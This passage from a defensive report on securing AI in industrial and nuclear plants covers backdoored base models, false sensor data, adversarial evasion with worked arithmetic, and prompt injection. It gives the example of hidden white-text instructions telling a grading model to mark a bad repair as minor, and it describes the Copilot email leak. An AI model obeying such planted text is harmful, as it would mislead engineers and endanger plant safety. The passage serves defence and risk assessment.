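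A bespoke model is not automatically more secure. A small team may have weaker controls than a large AI company, and a dishonest insider can do as much damage as an outside attacker. The team will also use the same public libraries as everyone else. The advantage of a bespoke model is that the dutyholder can, in principle, trace every film and label, and can rebuild the model from the beginning if it finds bad ones.

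The extra evidence matters most where nobody checks the model's output. In the British weld proposal, a radiographer may never see a film that the AI has cleared, so a planted fault could pass into service. A bespoke model, or one whose earlier training the supplier can document, would be easier to defend. Where a radiographer reads every film and the model only offers a second opinion, a fine-tuned model with the usual controls may be enough.

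Operators rarely have this choice with language models, but they can still decide what to use them for. CISA and its partners say that because language models are unreliable, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. The gaps in provenance support the same conclusion.

Whichever model the operator chooses, it should not check that model with another built from the same base model. Suppose one supplier provides the weld model and another provides a second model to verify its answers, but both fine-tuned the same downloaded image model. A backdoor in that image model could make both products clear the same cracked weld, even though they have different names and contracts and were fine-tuned on different radiographs.

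## Protecting AI in operation from manipulation

A model built by trustworthy developers from clean data can still produce misleading outputs if someone tampers with it in operation. The attacker may change the readings the model receives, the documents it searches or the settings around it, without altering the model itself. Ordinary tests give little protection against this because they measure the model's error rate on unaltered inputs.

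### Stuxnet and Triton

Attackers deceived operators and tried to disable protection well before plants used much AI. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. It made the controllers run the centrifuges in ways that damaged them, while it replayed normal readings to the monitoring system. Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges before anyone outside the plant identified it.

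In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers responsible for automatic shutdown at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They got in through an engineering computer that could program the controllers, and someone had left the controllers' key switches in the position that allows changes. The attackers' program, now known as Triton, could alter the controllers' memory, but it did not work as intended. Some controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the program. Staff had attributed an earlier shutdown to a mechanical fault.

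An attacker who combined the two methods could defeat several layers of protection at once. On the chemical vessel, an attacker could disable a trip that normally fails once in 1,000 demands, and then cause a demand. The failure rates in a safety case describe accidental failures, so they do not apply when an attacker chooses the timing.

### False sensor readings

False data injection is the deliberate falsification of readings. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes methods ranging from feeding in a constant value to replaying genuine recordings, as Stuxnet did. A replay is especially hard for an anomaly detector to recognise because it consists of genuine normal readings.

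Physics can expose a replay that a trained model misses. Suppose the vessel holds 2,000 kilograms of liquid, and each kilogram needs 3 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C. At the present feed rate, the reaction gives off 300 kilowatts. Cooling water flows through the jacket at 2 kilograms a second and leaves 12 °C warmer than it entered, so it removes

2 × 4.2 × 12 ≈ 100 kilowatts

The other 200 kilowatts must warm the vessel by 200 / (2,000 × 3) = 0.033 °C a second, or 2 °C a minute. If the display stays at 70 °C, at least one of the readings is false. To avoid this contradiction, the attacker would also have to falsify the flow and water temperature readings and keep all the readings consistent.

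*Diagnostics Using Nuclear Plant Cyber Attack Analysis Toolkit* (2023) reports a small test of ways to diagnose such attacks. The researchers ran a reactor simulator at full power, first for 70 seconds without an attack to check for false alarms, then in nine cases with altered signals. The slowest method gave the right diagnosis except when the attack affected all sensor channels at once. A trained classifier raised a false alarm with one mathematical setting but not with another. The researchers suggest that a plant would be safer with a few unhackable analogue sensors, enough to check the balance of energy and mass.

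Nine cases are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that misses a quarter of all attacks would still get all nine right about 8 per cent of the time. More cases are hard to obtain because, as *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* explains, real attacks on reactors are rare and can take many forms. Researchers therefore often create false data by scaling or disturbing steady readings. A supplier that reports a detection rate of 99 per cent has probably measured it on simulated attacks like these, so the share of real attacks the detector would miss remains unknown.

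### Inputs crafted to cause misclassification

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. A simple model shows why a slight change can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 vibration readings by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds the results and reports a fault if the total is above zero. Random noise of 0.01 on every reading mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by 0.01 × 0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 0.016. An attacker who knows the weights can choose whether to raise or lower each reading by 0.01 so that every change moves the total in the same direction. The total then shifts by 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5, about 30 times as much. Neural networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness, so a model can pass every test with ordinary noise and still be vulnerable to an evasion attack.

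*Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) tested attacks on models that diagnose machine faults from vibration signals. All the models were more than 99 per cent accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers then altered the test signals with two standard methods, one that makes a single change and one that makes many small changes in sequence. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave any wrong answer.

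| Model | Average success with a single change | Average success with many small steps |
|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| LeNet | 80.0% | 99.95% |
| DRN | 92.3% | 95.2% |

Attacks aimed at one particular wrong answer had much more varied success. These are often more dangerous, because an attacker who wants a pump to fail needs the model to report "healthy" rather than a different fault.

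The researchers altered stored signals rather than tampering with a running machine. In a plant, an attacker would need a way to change the data between the sensor and the model. Someone with that access could often replay a healthy pump's readings instead, which takes less skill. Crafted inputs are therefore a greater concern where the attacker can make only small changes, or where outsiders can supply the input, such as a scanned film from a contractor.

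Keeping a model secret protects it only partly. *RES-HD* (2022), a paper on fault diagnosis, explains that an attacker can develop altered inputs on their own model and use them on the target without knowing how the target works. In an exploratory attack, the attacker learns about the model without changing any data, for example by sending many inputs and studying the outputs. Confidence scores make this easier, so a plant should show them only to people who need them and limit how many queries each account can make.

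### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's question and the documents it searches as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. For example, if a plant uses a language model to grade condition reports, a contractor who wants to conceal a bad repair could add an instruction in white text to the margin of a report, directing the model to grade it as minor. An engineer who opened the report would not see the instruction, but the model would still process it.

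In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant. A single email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

The possible harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it can only answer questions, a hidden instruction can produce a wrong answer or omit a warning. If it can also create work orders or send emails, an attacker can use it to do the same. A sensible rule is to give the assistant only the permissions that the plant would give the least trusted person whose documents it reads. An archive of regulatory guides is fairly safe by this test because few people can add to it, but condition reports and supplier manuals have many authors. Filters can block known phrases, but an attacker can reword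 them.

CISA and its partners name prompt injection as a risk in their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise plants to inspect what goes into and comes out of an AI system, and to record which data leave the network and under whose identity. These checks help detect leaks, but they will not reveal that a report the AI graded "minor" should have been "serious". An engineer has to read a sample of the reports without seeing the AI's grade to catch that kind of error.

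### Stolen access and new connections

An attacker who steals an authorised user's password can often switch off the model's warnings or change its limits without having to deceive the model. AI agents add to the problem because they have their own accounts. CISA and its partners want logs to distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which of them closed a valve, for example.

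AI also gives plants a reason to connect networks that they used to keep apart. A maintenance model needs live readings, and some control devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial networks, argues in a white paper on ONR's website that an air gap, the complete separation of a network from all others, is becoming harder to keep as the main protection. The Dragos summary slides add that greater connectivity gives attackers more ways in. Dragos profits from such worries, but Stuxnet is independent evidence that air gaps can fail, since it crossed one before AI gave plants a reason to remove them.

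Collecting the data creates a further risk because years of stored temperatures, pressures and valve positions can show an attacker how the plant responds to disturbances. A model trained on the data may also retain readings that a control system would normally soon overwrite.

### An anomaly detector behind a one-way link

A data diode is a device that lets data flow in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the plant side to a light sensor on the other side. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no data can travel back, whatever software an attacker installs.

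Suppose the chemical plant sends its vessel readings through a diode to an anomaly detector on the office network. The detector warns an engineer when the readings look unusual.

| Attack | Does the link stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes over the detector's computer and sends commands to the cooling valve | Yes | No signal can travel back |
| A malicious detector update tries to spread to the controllers | Yes | No signal can travel back |
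| Someone on the plant side falsifies the temperature | No | The link carries false readings as well as true ones |
| A worker plugs an infected USB stick into a control computer | No | The program does not use the link |
| Someone on the office side steals the readings | No | The data have already left the plant |
| Someone on the office side hides the detector's warnings | No | The engineer sees only what the office computer shows |
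| Someone on the office side invents a warning | No | The engineer may act on it |

A false warning planted by an attacker is the easiest form of manipulation to overlook. If the screen shows that the cooling pump is about to fail, the engineer may tell the control room to stop it. Staff should therefore confirm any warning on the plant's own instruments before they act. They also can't assume that equipment is sound because the detector gives no warning, so the safety case should take no credit for the detector's warnings unless the detector itself is protected to the same standard.

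The diode also has a practical drawback because the plant side cannot confirm that its data arrived. The sender can number each message so that the detector can identify gaps and alert the engineer that the data are incomplete.

This arrangement suits AI that only informs or advises. A controller like the one in Yokkaichi has to send settings to valves, so it cannot sit behind a link that only carries data out. If engineers place it inside the control network, they still need a way to bring in new versions of the model, and a USB stick can carry malware, as happened with Stuxnet. They should at least check the supplier's signature on each update and test it on an isolated computer first.

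### The December 2025 guidance

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, recommend one-way transfer in voluntary guidance published on 3 December 2025. The guidance's four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe practices.

Under the first principle, the agencies want operators to know the particular risks of AI, train their staff and settle who is responsible for what. Under the second, operators first consider whether an established technology would do the job, which resembles the ALARP comparison. The agencies give the hypothetical example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before approving it, the operator sets targets for the benefit, such as 25 per cent less downtime, and security requirements, such as a log of every access to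 the data.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network that an attacker could use. Where data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that the operator audits.

The agencies' advice on human decisions depends on how active the AI is. If the AI only makes recommendations, these can go through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. If it influences control directly, a problem may escalate before anyone notices, so the agencies want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

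**Fallback** means returning to conventional automation or manual control. The operator should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before the plant falls back. This also better prepares the plant for an attack, because the operator can disconnect a suspect AI system without stopping production.

The agencies recommend that testing begin on purpose-built equipment, continue on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then move to the plant. They also recommend regular attacks by friendly testers. These attacks are the only tests on the list that search for inputs an attacker might deliberately choose, which random tests can miss. They can reveal a flaw but, unlike random tests, can't be used to estimate how many remain.

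**Incident response** plans should cover both attacks on the AI system and failures of it, including how to bypass or replace it. For the chemical vessel, the plan might name the person authorised to disconnect the AI controller, the backup version to restore and the checks to make before reconnecting the controller.

The guidance gives operators a good list of questions but few numbers. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office systems, so operators will find little elsewhere on how well a plant's AI must resist attack.

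### Zero trust

Zero trust security requires every person and device to prove its right to each connection, and defenders plan as if an attacker had already got in. Traditional network security, by contrast, concentrates on the boundary and trusts whatever is inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four US government departments and agencies and published on 29 April, adapts zero trust to industrial plants. It makes recommendations, mainly for American government bodies, and lists Triton, under its other name Trisis, among the malware built for industrial systems.

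Under the recommendations, the AI controller could write only to the cooling valve. It would have no connection to the safety controllers, because CISA advises plants to separate control systems from safety systems. The supplier could reach the AI controller only during an agreed maintenance period, through one closely monitored computer and with a second proof of identity.

The guide also describes two ways to detect an intruder. The first learns a baseline of normal network traffic and flags departures from it. This works well in plants because their traffic changes little, but the learning period has to include every mode of operation, or the first start-up after a long shutdown will look like an attack. The second defines which messages are valid, much as engineers define the limits of a simple safety device. It is well suited to an AI that may set a valve only between 30 and 100 per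 cent.

### The American nuclear rule and IEC 62443

American nuclear operators must also comply with 10 CFR 73.54, a rule the NRC adopted in 2009. It requires "high assurance" that cyber attacks cannot defeat computers used for safety, security or emergency functions, or for support systems whose failure would harm those functions. Operators must identify these computers, protect them with several layers of defence, and assess the cyber risk of any modification before making it. In 2010 the NRC decided that the rule also covers equipment outside the reactor, such as parts of the turbine system, if it can affect radiological safety.

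The rule does not mention AI, but it protects data and software from alteration, and a trained model consists of both. The operator would have to determine whether an attacker could cause reactor shutdowns through false advice from the turbine maintenance AI. If so, the AI needs protection under the rule. The NRC's guidance describes one acceptable design, in which data flow only outwards from the most protected networks, so the one-way link fits existing practice. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to revise its reactor security rules, so operators should check the current text.

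IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them, called conduits. Safety equipment belongs in a separate zone from other equipment. If they can't be separated, the whole zone counts as safety-related. An AI controller that shares a zone with the safety trip would therefore have to meet the trip's security requirements.

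Each zone has a target security level from 1 to 4. Security levels describe the attacker, whereas the similarly named safety integrity levels describe a failure probability. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 against sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources. The requirements include identity, permissions, data integrity and restricted data flow. A supplier could meet all of them with a weld model that one altered film can fool, because the standards cover the security of the computer and the data but not how the model responds to a crafted input.

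In August 2026, British ministers proposed letting the government stop companies in critical sectors from buying high-risk suppliers' technology, according to nuclear-news' *UK seeks to tighten security of supply chains after Iran-linked cyber attacks* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Parliament still had to approve the change. Under a ban, an operator with an AI system from such a supplier might have to replace the model and repeat its tests.

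### How AI has changed the attackers

By late 2026, AI had made attacks quicker to prepare and reduced the skill they required. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

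A plant may have chosen security level 2 under IEC 62443 because few people combined hacking skills with knowledge of industrial controllers. If an AI model can supply that knowledge, an attacker with simple means may now act like the attackers level 3 is meant to stop, and the plant needs to reconsider its choice.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028 (Milmo, 2026, *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*). British intelligence normally uses that phrase for a probability of 80 to 90 per cent. The forecast covers food, health and finance as well as energy, so it does not mean that any particular plant is likely to be attacked. Ransomware gangs usually want money, so a chemical company may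 face a plant shutdown more often than a deliberate runaway reaction.

States are also a threat. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and linked about three-quarters of them to states. In August, *Britain 'must brace for more Iranian cyber attacks'* (Sabur, 2026) reported that hackers affiliated with Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days. The Financial Times described it as a small gas plant. The attack shows that a hostile group was willing and able to stop a British plant, but not what AI adds to the threat.

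### Where safety and security conflict

Faster attacks worsen an old disagreement between security teams, who want to install software patches at once, and safety teams, who first want to know that the patched system still works. Suppose a supplier fixes a flaw in the library that runs the vessel's AI controller, attackers can exploit the flaw within five days, and a full retest takes three weeks. The plant is exposed for 16 days if it waits for the retest, or runs an untested controller for three weeks if it patches immediately.

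The plant can avoid both by switching to conventional control while it tests the patched version, but it loses three weeks of the AI's savings. Testing may take less time if the model file is unchanged, because engineers can run the same recorded inputs through the old and new software and compare the outputs. Where no fallback exists, CISA's zero trust guide recommends isolating the vulnerable system, restricting its communications and monitoring it more closely until it can be patched. The guide also recommends patching equipment at the edge of the network more often, because attackers reach it first and the process depends on it less.

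The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners contains a similar tension. It advises operators to keep refining their models with new data, but each refined version needs revalidation before use.

Access controls can also endanger a plant. If an account locks after three wrong passwords, an operator who mistypes during a runaway reaction can lose control of the valve. The zero trust guide treats emergency access as essential and suggests special accounts for it. The plant should monitor these accounts closely because attackers may try to use them. Encryption can also delay urgent messages. A digital signature is often safer because it proves who sent a command and leaves the message readable even after a certificate expires.

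The hardest conflict is over automatic shutdown. If a monitor stops the plant whenever readings look suspicious, an attacker can force a shutdown by sending suspicious readings. If the monitor ignores such readings, an attacker can hide a real danger. The guide suggests basing the decision on which system the attacker has compromised. A compromised safety network may justify a shutdown because the plant's last automatic protection is no longer reliable, while a compromised engineering computer that is disconnected from the plant may not. A compromised AI controller falls between these cases, since the plant can usually keep running with the controller disconnected, as long as the automatic trip is separate from it.

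### Britain's risk register and cyber maturity

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. The accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lowers the "barrier for entry". The government estimates the likelihood of malicious risks over two years, instead of the five it uses for accidents, because malicious threats change more quickly.

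Pashby (2026) reports in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* that the sentence about AI also appears in the register's entry on civil nuclear sites. The guide applies the same words to cyber attacks in general, so they are not a separate finding about reactors. The new entry covers any malicious attack on a nuclear site, whereas the 2025 edition listed cyber attacks separately. An earlier entry, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, described an attack that led to the controlled shutdown of a nuclear station.

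The 2026 scenario also describes a disruption, in which operations stop until investigators have shown that the critical safety and security systems are unaffected. EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, told Pashby that the scenario is not a safety risk. That is a fair reading, but the register describes a reasonable worst case and leaves out very unlikely extremes and the most sensitive risks. It therefore cannot show that a cyber attack could never cause a release. The scenario does show the value of evidence that staff can check quickly. An operator that can compare every installed model and setting with a trusted record will restart sooner than one that has to investigate from the beginning.

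ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) welcomes the nuclear industry's progress on cyber security. The Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report of 8 October 2026, as quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), is more critical. The inspector judged the sector safe and secure and found that basic capability was improving, but concluded that overall cyber maturity "remains below the level expected". The shortfalls were greatest in strategy, governance, risk management, reporting, resourcing, culture and leadership.

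These are mostly management weaknesses, and a data diode will not correct them. An AI system needs someone to approve its network connections, review its permissions, pay for its retests after a patch and decide when to disconnect it. A site that has not assigned these responsibilities for its existing computers will find it harder to assign them for AI, because the people who understand the model, the network and the plant often work in different departments or companies.
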